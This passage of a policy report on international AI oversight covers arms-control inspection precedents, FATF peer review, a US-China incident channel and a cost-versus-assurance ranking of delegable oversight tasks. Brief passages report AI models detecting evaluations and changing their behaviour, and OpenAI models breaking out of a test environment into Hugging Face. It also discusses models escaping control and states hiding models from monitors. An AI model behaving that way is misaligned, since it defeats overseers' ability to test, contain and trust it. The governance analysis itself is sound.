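The United States and the Soviet Union went further without an international body. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the treaty as their first arms control agreement to use intrusive verification, including inspections and extensive data exchanges.

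In June 1988, 30 Soviet inspectors moved to Utah to watch the gates of the Hercules plant, which made the American Pershing II missile. The Americans chose to watch a factory at Votkinsk, a city near the Ural Mountains that was then closed to foreigners. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012) recounts that the Soviet team checked every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile. The inspectors did not need to enter the workshops, where the factories could keep making rockets the treaty allowed.

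Each side could also inspect the other's missile bases at short notice, up to 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five, or 185 times in total. The host provided escorts. Allied countries with missiles on their soil also had to agree to the inspections, according to the protocol published by FAS. Inspectors would similarly need Norway's agreement to visit CoreWeave's data center there.

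This arrangement exposed each country to its main enemy, with no neutral inspector. Both governments accepted the risk partly because they were scrapping the missiles, so an enemy had little to gain from knowing how they worked. They also had the same rights, and each could retaliate if the other obstructed its inspectors. From 2011, under the New START treaty, American and Russian officers even counted warheads on missiles in active service, though the host could cover the warheads to hide their shape. Neither country has let an international body count warheads on its missiles.

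The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. When the United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile, which Russia denied, neither side had a right to send inspectors to settle the dispute. The treaty lapsed in August 2019 after the United States withdrew. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) gives Russian noncompliance as a key reason for the withdrawal.

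### Where AI resembles the earlier cases

States found inspections easiest to accept when inspectors could count large objects, both sides had the same rights, the host controlled the visit and the inspectors had a narrow question to answer. AI hardware meets the first condition well. A standard server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so 30,000 chips would fill 3,750 servers weighing nearly 490 tonnes in total. Their owner would struggle to move them out unnoticed in the five days before a challenge inspection. The question can also be narrow. In one proposal Belfield describes, an auditor learns whether a chip is in use but nothing about what it is computing.

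Model weights differ from missiles and plutonium because they are easy to copy. A missile destroyed in front of inspectors was gone, but a company that deletes a model in front of them may have another copy elsewhere. A seal on a container of plutonium helps show that the material is still inside, but a seal on a file would not rule out duplicates. The challenge-inspection timetable would also be far too slow, because in five days the owner of a one-terabyte model could send it out over a gigabit line more than 50 times. The chemical treaty provides for checks on departing vehicles, but it exempts people leaving the site and does not mention data cables.

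Managed access would work less well in a data center than in a chemical plant. Staff at the plant can cover computers or log them off, and inspectors can still test the pipes for nerve agent. In a data center, those measures would hide most of what the inspectors had come to check. The host would have to offer some other proof, probably a sealed test or a record of the computations.

AI also changes much faster than diplomats can negotiate. After about four years of meetings, the Trilateral Initiative's experts had only provisional specifications for their machine and had not yet set the minimum mass. The delay did not harm the design, because plutonium's properties stayed the same. AI companies, however, release new frontier models every few months, so a test could be out of date before the parties agreed on it. Plutonium also emits the same radiation whether or not anyone measures it. But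 Rost points out that recent AI models can detect an evaluation and change their behavior, and that full access to weights and training logs does not solve the problem.

Private ownership is less new, since the Hercules plant belonged to a company and chemical inspectors visit private factories. But American law gives owners strong rights. Under the U.S. Code's *Facility agreements*, the government can't sign away a chemical company's right to refuse an inspection. The remedy for leaks, withholding half of the country's annual OPCW dues, would also look very small to an AI company. The U.S. Senate capped those dues at $25 million in 1997, before adjustment for inflation, so the OPCW would have lost at most $12.5 million a year. A frontier model costs far more than that to train, and the company would not receive the withheld money.

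Equal inspection rights would be hard to arrange because the United States has so many known data centers and China's total is uncertain. Negotiators could copy the INF quotas and give each side, say, 20 visits a year. If the United States had 60 qualifying sites and China had 20, Chinese inspectors could visit a third of the American sites each year, while American inspectors could visit every declared Chinese one. The United States would get more assurance about declared sites from the same number of visits, so China would probably ask for something in return.

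Mahley's comparison of chemistry and biology may be the most useful guide to what governments would accept. The largest training runs resemble chemical production because they need big, recognizable sites that inspectors can list and revisit. Running a finished model is more like biology, since it may need only two ordinary servers, and nobody could keep a complete list of such servers. A government could therefore accept inspections to enforce a cap on training but reject inspections of how people use AI, for much the same reasons that the United States accepted the chemical treaty and rejected the biological protocol.

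## Peer review among states as an alternative to inspection

A government that would turn inspectors away from a data center may still let foreign officials question its regulators. In a *peer review*, states examine one another's laws and practice against agreed criteria and publish what they find, but they cannot order the reviewed state to change anything. Governments already review one another this way on money laundering, nuclear safety and human rights.

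### How a review works

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created to set standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, runs one of the most demanding versions and calls it a mutual evaluation. The procedure that FATF (2022) drew up for its current round has six stages:

1. *Criteria.* Members agree on 40 recommendations about laws and institutions, and on 11 outcomes that a working system should achieve.
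2. *Self-report.* Seven months before the visit, the country explains how its laws have changed since its last review. About three months later it sends evidence on the outcomes.
3. *Visit.* Five or six experts, mostly from other member countries, spend 13 to 16 working days there. They question ministries, police and regulators, and can meet private companies without an official in the room.
4. *Draft and reply.* The team writes a draft in six weeks and the country has four weeks to comment. After a second draft, the two sides meet to settle what they can.
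5. *Finding.* All the members discuss the report, usually for three or four hours, then adopt and publish it.
6. *Follow-up.* The country has about three years to carry out the most important recommendations.

The country may redact documents, but it has to show that its system works, so missing evidence can lower its rating. If it misses a deadline, the team can finish the report with the information it has. Members change the text only by consensus, so a government unhappy with a rating has to persuade the other members.

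A reviewed state keeps its power to decide, because it can ignore every recommendation. It also exposes few secrets, because the assessors mostly see laws, statistics and case files that the government has chosen, and they sign confidentiality agreements. The visit is mildly intrusive and takes place largely in meeting rooms. However, the state gives up the final say on how well it has performed, and a bad report may damage its reputation or, under FATF's system, reduce investment.

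### Three systems compared

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took effect in 1996, more than 90 parties review one another's reports on civil nuclear power plants. The Universal Periodic Review, run by the UN Human Rights Council since 2008, covers the human rights record of every UN member.

| | FATF | Convention on Nuclear Safety | Universal Periodic Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between reviews | 5 to 11 years | About 3 years | About 4 to 5 years |
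| Visit to the country | 13 to 16 working days | None | None |
| Discussion | 3 to 4 hours among members | Written questions, then a confidential session | 3.5 hours in public |
| Result | Published report with ratings | Published summary of the meeting | Recommendations that the state may accept or merely note |
| Possible penalty | Public listing | None | None |

The nuclear convention requires governments to separate the regulator of nuclear plants from anyone who promotes nuclear power. Japan's regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan went through four review meetings between 1999 and 2008 without changing this, and set up an independent regulator only in 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident. Switzerland then proposed an amendment that would have pushed members to upgrade existing plants. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 the members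 settled for a non-binding declaration.

The human rights review is the least intrusive of the three and probably has the least effect on powerful states. The reviewed country speaks for 70 of the session's 210 minutes, so if 160 other countries want to comment, each has about 52 seconds. China received 428 recommendations in 2024 and accepted 290 in full, but a government can accept a recommendation by declaring that it already complies. The United States accepted most of the recommendations from its 2020 review, at least in part, but later stopped participating in the process.

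### What a place on the grey list costs

FATF applies stronger pressure by publishing a "grey list" of countries that have serious weaknesses and have agreed to work on them, and a "black list" of those it considers high-risk. The grey list had 22 entries after June 2026, according to Sanction Scanner's *FATF Plenary June 2026* (2026). In October FATF removed four of them, including Bulgaria and Monaco, and kept Iran, North Korea and Myanmar on the black list, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). That leaves 18 on the grey list.

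FATF does not tell anyone to stop doing business with a grey-listed country. Banks may do so anyway, because checking customers there costs more and a mistake could bring a fine.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, by International Monetary Fund economists Kida and Paetzold (2021), estimates how much money gray-listing drives away. It uses data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 countries, mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which had been listed. Listed countries tend to have other problems that also put off investors. To separate the effects, Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to select, from 2,842 variables such as exchange rates and American interest rates, those that predicted either capital flows or listing. They then compared listed and unlisted periods while holding the selected variables constant.

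They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5 percent. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3 to 3.6 percent of that GDP. A country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, would lose about $1.9 billion of inflows in a quarter.

That estimate may be too high. Listings made up only 0.7 percent of the observations, and the result ranged from 4.8 to 8.2 percent depending on how many quarters around a listing the economists counted. Several earlier studies had found little or no effect. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from adjustments banks make beforehand. They estimated a fall of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650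 million in the same example. Even this is a substantial loss for a poor country, and inflows recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the drop after a country left the list.

Neither study shows how much the United States or China would lose. Kida and Paetzold excluded China because of its size and did not include the United States. But Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and banks can stop lending to a small country far more easily than they can stop using dollars.

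### How the United States responded to its reviews

Reviewers found serious gaps in American rules on identifying a company's real owners, according to FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016). Criminals can use companies with hidden owners to move money. In January 2021, Congress passed a law that required companies to tell the Treasury who owned them. FATF raised its rating of the American rules from "non compliant" to "largely compliant" in response to progress since 2016, as its *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) records.

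The Trump administration then reversed course and permanently exempted domestic companies in a rule of August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). The original requirement was meant to reach 32 million companies. The narrower one covers an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year, according to FATF's next evaluation, published on December 1, 2026, and quoted in Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026). FATF gave the United States the same "low" rating for ownership transparency in that evaluation as it had ten years earlier.

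FATF placed the United States in "enhanced follow-up", with three years to make improvements, rather than on the grey list. The United States scored well on nine of the 11 outcomes, so this was not necessarily favoritism. The Treasury presented the report as recognition that the American system works.

Peer review can put heavy pressure on a weak state, but a strong state can ignore the parts it dislikes. Still, the United States received reviewers from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in March 2026, two months after it announced its withdrawal from 66 other organizations. FATF also puts pressure on Iran and North Korea, which may help explain why Washington tolerates FATF's criticism.

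### What exists for AI

AI has no peer review of governments, but two existing programs resemble parts of one.

The G7's 2023 code of conduct for advanced AI came out of talks called the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD launched a voluntary reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies answer a seven-part questionnaire on matters such as how they identify risks, protect their systems and handle incidents. The OECD published the first 20 reports that April, including those of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none from a Chinese laboratory.

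The framework amounts to the self-report stage of a peer review. No outside team visits a company to check its answers, and the OECD does not grade them. A company gives up almost nothing by taking part because it decides what to disclose. Readers can at least compare the answers and see which questions a company has avoided, and a later reviewer could hold it to what it wrote.

The second program is joint testing by the international network of national AI institutes, whose founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China. It ran three exercises in its first year:

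| Exercise | What the institutes tested | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | General knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages in Meta's Llama 3.1 | Small differences in test settings changed the scores |
| Early 2025 | Safeguards of two models, from Mistral and Google, in ten languages | Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and automatic graders made mistakes |
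| July 2025 | AI agents' handling of sensitive data, fraud and cybersecurity tasks | Settings such as the number of attempts affected results, and people had to read the agents' records to understand failures |

The institutes ran the exercises mainly to improve their methods. In the first two, they used models whose weights anyone could download, so no company had to reveal a secret. The findings matter for peer review because two honest governments could test the same model and get different scores. They would have to agree on the test settings before either could use a score as evidence against the other.

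The American and British institutes have also tested closed models together. In December 2024 they published their results for OpenAI's o1, which the company had voluntarily given them access to. In the American tests, o1 solved 45 percent of 40 cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier reference model. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

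### A review of the United States

Belfield mentions a 2023 proposal, modeled partly on FATF, for an international AI organization that would certify countries. A first peer review could be more modest and end in a published report with no certificate.

If the United States agreed to such a review on FATF's timetable, six officials from Brazil, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea could spend three weeks in Washington and San Francisco. The table shows what they might ask.

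| Question | What the government shows | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Does it know about large training runs before they start? | Reporting rules and the number of notices it received | Chip counts, locations and training methods |
| Does anyone outside the company test a model before release? | Dates, types of test and a summary of results | Weights, test questions and classified thresholds |
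| Can it stop a dangerous release? | Its legal powers and a record of when it used them | Intelligence behind each decision |
| Does it follow up on incidents? | Case files chosen by the reviewers, with redactions | Customer data and working attack code |
| Do companies protect their weights? | Security standards and auditors' conclusions | Details of the defenses |
| Does it help other countries after an incident? | Its replies to foreign requests, if those countries agree | Confidential diplomatic messages |

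The reviewers would also meet laboratory staff without government officials present. They could compare a company's published safety policy with the findings of national institutes or auditors, a check that Belfield recommends as an unintrusive way to begin monitoring. Because the reviewers would not see weights or training code, they would not need most of the export licenses that foreign inspectors might need.

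The third question would probably produce a frank discussion. The government could point to the June 2026 directive as proof that it can stop a release within hours. The reviewers could ask what test officials had applied and whether a company could have known the rule beforehand. They would also ask for the framework on early access to models, which the White House has refused to publish. If officials withheld it, the reviewers could not judge its quality, but they could report that the United States had failed to show that it had a good framework.

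The United States and China would find it difficult to agree on whether a Chinese official could join the team reviewing American oversight. Including one would make Beijing more likely to believe the report, and Washington would risk much less than if it let a Chinese inspector into a data center. But even redacted case files could help a rival learn where American oversight is weak. The two governments might agree to leave each other's officials out of the first round, or to admit them only to the final discussion.

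An unfavorable peer review would do the United States little economic harm. Banks might withdraw from a country after a poor financial review, but AI companies would not withdraw from the country that designs most of the chips and leading models. The review might still influence foreign governments that are deciding whether to buy American AI systems, or members of Congress who already want stricter rules. A smaller country could suffer much more if chip suppliers began to treat a bad review as a reason not to sell to it.

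### Would reviewers miss a dangerous model?

The main objection to peer review is that reviewers examine a country's written rules and not its AI models. A country could have excellent laws and a well-staffed regulator while one of its laboratories trained a model that could escape human control. If the government itself were hiding the project, the reviewers would see only the files it had prepared for them.

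The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) rates a country's results separately from its laws. In 2026 it found the United States compliant or largely compliant with 30 of its 40 recommendations but gave it low ratings for two outcomes. Peer reviewers of AI regulation could do the same by following real cases. If regulators had received 40 incident reports and neglected ten, a random sample of eight would include at least one neglected report 92 percent of the time. For each sampled report, the reviewers could ask which agency received it and what the agency did next.

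Peer review works well where the danger comes from neglect. A regulator that has never tested a frontier model would have trouble hiding that from six specialists reviewing its work for three weeks. Peer review is poor at detecting deliberate deception, because a random sample of reported incidents cannot include one that nobody reported. It therefore cannot verify that rival states are keeping to a cap on training, and they would still need inspectors or some other technical check.

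Reviewers could narrow the gap by adding a joint test. The reviewed country's institute would run an agreed set of questions on a frontier model while foreign specialists watched, and only the scores would leave the room. The specialists would learn whether the institute was competent, and perhaps something about the model. But the model's developer would choose which model to provide, and it might have a more dangerous one that it had not released.

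Reviews are also slow. FATF judged the American system as it stood during the March 2026 visit and published its report more than eight months later. An AI review on that schedule would not have covered the June directive, the break-in at Hugging Face or the White House Accord. Members could ask for yearly written updates and reopen a review within weeks of a serious incident. The reviewed government would then have to answer questions at a time it had not chosen, probably while it was still investigating the incident.

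## Which oversight tasks states might delegate, ranked by cost

Governments could delegate ten oversight tasks to outsiders, including peer review, and some would cost a leading state far more than others. The ranking below scores each task from 0 to 3 on four kinds of cost. The scores are this report's own judgment, and another reader of the same evidence could reasonably change many of them by a point.

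| Score | Secrets exposed | Decisions lost | Legal change needed | Difficulty of exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing new | None | None | The state can stop at once and leaves nothing behind |
| 1 | A few facts, mostly of the state's choosing | Outsiders influence how others judge the state | A license, regulation or executive order | Leaving looks bad, or rivals keep facts that soon go out of date |
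| 2 | Facts a rival could use in its planning | The state accepts a fixed limit or heavy pressure to change policy | A new statute | Leaving takes months, or rivals keep facts of lasting value |
| 3 | The product of frontier research | Outsiders can stop the work | A treaty and statutes, with likely court challenges | The state suffers a loss it cannot reverse |

The next table applies this scale to the United States, assuming that no task has special safeguards. The last two columns are explained later.

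| Task | Secrets | Decisions | Law | Exit | Total | Total with secrets doubled | Total for a state without a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Incident notification | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Shared test methods | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Testing released models | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Peer review | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
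| Declarations of computing capacity | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Remote monitoring | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Data-center inspection | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Access to unreleased weights | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Power to halt training | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 5 |

### Reasons for the scores

A scientific panel reads published work and makes no decisions, so it scores zero on every measure. An incident alert may reveal a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed, but the government sending it chooses what to disclose and can stop sending alerts at any time.

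Shared test methods carry slightly more risk than they seem to. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that techniques for drawing out a model's full ability in a test can also help a rival improve its own models. Shared methods can also become binding indirectly, because World Trade Organization rules require countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones. Testing released models adds the risk of an unfavorable verdict on a company's products and perhaps the need for an export license, though the company can close the testers' accounts at any time.

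In a peer review, the government shows redacted files and no longer makes the final judgment on its own performance. It can leave, but leaving just before a bad report would draw attention to the report. Declarations of computing capacity leave all decisions with the state. They score 2 for secrets because a rival can use them to work out the largest model the state could train. They need little new law, since in 2023 an executive order was enough to make American cloud companies report large clusters.

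Continuous readings from a data center could reveal surges in military work, and Congress would probably have to pass a law requiring private owners to install the instruments. An owner can unplug an instrument within minutes, although the other parties would notice. Inspection requires a treaty, a warrant procedure and often export licenses, and inspectors still remember a site's layout after they leave.

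Access to unreleased weights scores 3 for both secrets and exit because nobody can recall a stolen copy. The power to halt training scores 3 on everything except secrets, because an oversight body could order a stop knowing only that a large training run was under way. A state that paused while a rival continued might never recover its lead.

China's scores would differ somewhat. The Chinese government can order companies to cooperate more easily than the US government can, so legal change would be easier for China. But its declarations would reveal more than US ones would, because outsiders know so little about its data centers.

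### How the order changes

If secrets count double, only the two most costly tasks swap places. When secrets count *w* times as much as each other cost, access to model weights scores 6 + 3*w* and the power to halt scores 9 + *w*, so access to model weights ranks as more costly once *w* exceeds 1.5. If secrets counted triple, the power to halt would tie with inspection at 12. A government that cares most about its freedom to decide might double that cost instead, which would put the power to halt ahead of access to model weights by 13 to 10.

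The order changes far more when a state without a frontier laboratory or large data center scores the tasks. It has no unreleased weights to expose, so it loses nothing by giving inspectors access to weights. Most of its remaining points come from having to pass the laws that a monitoring or inspection treaty requires.

Peer review's score, by contrast, rises from 3 points for a leading state to 5 for a small country that depends on foreign chip suppliers. A poor report would put heavy pressure on the small country to change its policy (2 points), and leaving would be almost as damaging (another 2). It would also have to show reviewers a few facts about its regulators (1). Smaller states may therefore see peer review as a burden even if leading states see it as a modest offer.

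### What states had accepted by December 2026

Almost all agreements so far cover the tasks that least threaten states' sovereignty and security. The UN has its scientific panel, and Bucknall and colleagues note that an interim scientific report on advanced AI brought together 30 countries, including the United States and China, in May 2024. National institutes have jointly developed test methods. The American and British institutes have also tested some closed models, including models not yet on sale, with the developers' permission and without handing weights to an international body. No AI-leading state has agreed to let an international body monitor its data centers, inspect them or halt its training runs.

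The European Union is a partial exception. Its 27 members let the European Commission supervise general-purpose models and order a developer to withdraw one from the European market. But this power covers sales rather than training, and it rests on decades of shared lawmaking that the United States and China do not have.

The match between the ranking and what states have accepted is weaker evidence than it looks. Anyone who already knows which tasks states accepted will tend to rate those tasks as requiring states to give up little, and governments usually begin with easy tasks whatever the subject.

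The American vote against the UN panel's members fits the ranking worst. The panel scores 0 and exchanging incident alerts scores 1, yet the US government agreed to exchange alerts with China seven months after that vote. Washington probably objects to who performs a task as well as to the task. The incident channel is bilateral, so it delegates no authority. Adding two points for any task given to a permanent UN body would give the panel a higher score than the channel.

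### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

*China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 to hold talks on AI. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

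Both governments announced the result at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical statements, which both announce a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November 2026, while China's State Council said it would be in November.

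The United States and China used different names for their dialogue. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term for the technology, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The statement from China's State Council called it the AI Dialogue.

In a November 10 speech reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That exchange would add shared test methods, the next task in the ranking.

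A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen summit, as AsiaOne reported it, covered military AI and chip exports but not alerts. It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place separately from that summit.

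The definition of an incident matters most. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, they attacked no known Chinese system. If the channel covers only threats to the other country's national security, Washington might have told Beijing nothing. If it covers any escape from a test environment, Washington would have had to alert Beijing while engineers were still repairing the fault. Chinese intelligence would then have learned where OpenAI's defenses had failed.

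The two governments also have to answer each other's calls. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined to speak to the American defense secretary. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, even with the rivalry and American accusations of AI theft.

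### Where rivals can cooperate safely

Bucknall and colleagues examined the same problem in technical research. They asked whether working with a rival on AI safety might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance at sabotage. They judged four areas of work by these risks and found verification research and writing common protocols less risky than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations.

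Their view of protocols supports the low scores for incident notification and shared test methods. A common definition of an AI incident, for example, mostly records what both sides already know. Their view of verification is compatible with ranking monitoring and inspection as high-cost tasks, though the two seem to conflict, because helping to design a power meter has a much lower cost than letting a rival attach one to a data center. For evaluations, joint development can be the higher-cost step. Developing tests for cyberattacks together could reveal a good deal about each country's methods, while testing a model already on sale reveals much less.

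Joint design has its own risk, because a rival could hide a back door in the equipment and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying people to find flaws. Like the scores above, their assessment is a judgment, and they did not test it on negotiators.

### Do the cheap tasks provide any safety?

Oversight tasks may rank low on cost because they change very little. The table lists each task's cost beside its *assurance*, meaning how confident a rival could be, after a clean result, that nobody was secretly building a dangerous model. Like cost, assurance is a judgment scored from 0 to 3.

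| Task | Cost | Assurance | What could escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | 0 | 0 | What any particular state is doing |
| Incident notification | 1 | 1 | Incidents the sender hides or overlooks |
| Shared test methods | 2 | 0 | Everything, until someone runs the tests |
| Testing released models | 3 | 1 | Unreleased models |
| Peer review | 3 | 1 | Deliberate deception |
| Declarations of computing capacity | 4 | 1 | Undeclared sites |
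| Remote monitoring | 6 | 2 | Undeclared sites and disguised work |
| Data-center inspection | 8 | 2 | Undeclared sites and most of what the chips calculate |
| Access to unreleased weights | 9 | 2 | Models the developer does not present |
| Power to halt training | 10 | 0 | Anything that other checks fail to find |

Every task with a cost score below 6 scores 1 or lower for assurance. A government could delegate all of these tasks and still have little idea whether its rival was training a forbidden model. This is the best argument against treating the 2026 agreements as the beginning of control over frontier AI.

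The power to halt training offers no assurance on its own, because an oversight body can stop only the work it knows about. Restraint that outsiders can't verify has a similar weakness. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown and OpenAI scaled back its own development, according to ABC News. An official in Beijing had no reliable way to confirm either.

States need less assurance that others are complying when both sides want to prevent the same accident. Bucknall and colleagues cite an example from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The United States did not need to check whether the Soviet Union installed the locks, because the Soviets had their own reasons to install them. Sharing incident alerts and better tests could similarly help states guard against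 escaped models, but it would do very little against a government that had decided to cheat.

States can also become more confident that others are complying without delegating anything. The first American and Soviet limits on strategic missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites and other national means of observation instead of inspectors. Declarations of computing capacity would provide more assurance if each country compared them with its own satellite images and intelligence. Baker and colleagues note that a state may be able to gather such intelligence alone, but they consider its effectiveness unclear and expect third parties to find it harder to check.

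Advances in training could weaken this combination. Scher and Thiergart warn that many modest sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, may be able to carry out a large run together. Six such sites would have the 30,000 H100s needed to complete a run of 10^26 operations in about three months, ignoring time lost sending data between them. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onward rather than relying on finding secret buildings. But a treaty that covered sites this small would apply to many more owners and countries, and would be harder for states to accept.

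### Making the expensive tasks cheaper

The scores so far describe tasks without safeguards. Careful drafting and suitable equipment could reduce several of them.

| Task | Safeguard | Cost without it | Cost with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of computing capacity | The state reports broad size bands instead of exact figures | 4 | 3 |
| Remote monitoring | The instrument reports only whether a site passed a fixed limit | 6 | 5 |
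| Data-center inspection | Inspectors check only chip counts and wiring | 8 | 7 |
| Access to unreleased weights | A sealed test gives the inspector a short result | 9 | 5 |
| Power to halt training | The treaty fixes the ceiling and allows withdrawal | 10 | 8 |

The sealed test makes the largest difference, cutting the scores for both secrets and exit from 3 to 1. Checking an unreleased model would then score lower than ordinary remote monitoring. However, nobody has yet shown that the hardware can resist a determined state, so a cautious government would still use the higher scores.

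The wiring check in the table is an example of a *narrow mandate*. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group can run models for customers, but it cannot efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would have to enter the building and monitor the equipment, but would not need to see any code.

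The sovereignty cost of delegating the power to halt depends heavily on how the restriction ends. Finke calls a condition for raising an agreed ceiling a *relaxation condition*, and one that ends the agreement for good a *termination condition*. He reviewed arms control and environmental treaties and found that they mainly provide for individual countries to withdraw, and that none has specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Omitting a withdrawal clause would be a mistake, because under the international law of treaties, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that does not mention withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the treaty's nature implies it.

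Finke judges relaxation conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how much sovereignty they preserve, how easily everyone can verify them and whether they have worked before, in that order of importance. The main options have different weaknesses:

- *A fixed expiry date* is easy to verify, but companies may spend the last months preparing to race.
- *Approval by a council of experts* may track the danger better, but governments could come to disagree with it.
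- *Withdrawal after extraordinary events* preserves sovereignty, but the other parties may dispute whether the events justify it, as they did when North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

He recommends combining a fixed period for the limits with the emergency exit as a safeguard. During that period, a new organization would work out the conditions for safe development. The exit's four months' notice is short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that other researchers had studied.

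Even four months' notice gives the other parties useful warning. A state with 30,000 H100s that waited out the four months and then spent 96 days on a training run of 10^26 operations would finish about seven months after announcing its departure. Finke assumes the United States leads China by about that long. A state that broke the treaty secretly would give no warning, so an exit clause reduces the sovereignty cost but cannot replace verification.

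If oversight starts with only two countries, third states get no vote, but each country may expose more secrets to its rival. Bilateral steps therefore work best for tasks that reveal little, such as alerts and shared definitions, while a third party becomes more attractive for inspections.

Governments could also accept a higher cost if they got something in return. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States could replace some broad chip export bans with checks on how buyers use the chips, which would let American companies sell more. China wants looser chip controls, so this looks like the basis for a trade. But in the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. According to AsiaOne, Bessent called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous"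 Chinese models.

### Do small steps lead to larger ones?

Supporters of a gradual approach, including Amodei, who has proposed a staged plan, expect modest agreements to make ambitious ones possible. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing saw signs of this in the September summit. He said in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Sarah Kreps of Cornell University was more doubtful, telling ABC News that competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

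One encouraging precedent is the treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974. It did not take effect for 16 years, largely because Washington doubted that it could verify the limit. A limited experiment in 1988, in which each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, helped to remove that obstacle. The two countries agreed on verification rules two years later, and the treaty came into force that December.

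Diplomatic talks on AI have a less encouraging record. American and Chinese officials held a dialogue in Geneva in May 2024 and planned more. But in September 2026, China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, Roytburg reported. It is unclear what the ministry meant by "first", but the Geneva talks had not grown into a lasting process. The Trilateral Initiative on plutonium produced working equipment, but governments still lost interest.

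Governments can also be more reluctant to take a small step if they expect it to lead to larger ones, as Washington's fear of drift shows. A fixed expiry date or a rule that every new task needs fresh consent would help, because a government could then accept the first step without committing itself to the next. Either safeguard would also make the expansion of oversight less automatic, which some of its supporters would regret.

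The small steps most likely to lead to a later agreement are therefore those that solve a problem the agreement would face. An incident channel might help the two governments trust each other's warnings, but it will not help them count chips or test a sealed computer. Joint work on verification equipment could help with those tasks, and neither country would have to install the equipment to test it.

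Larger agreements may also come suddenly. Baker and colleagues cite the responses to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks as evidence that a severe threat can produce deep cooperation fairly quickly, even between rivals. After a serious AI accident, governments might accept within weeks oversight that they had refused for years, but they could use only the methods that engineers had already built and tested by trying to break them.
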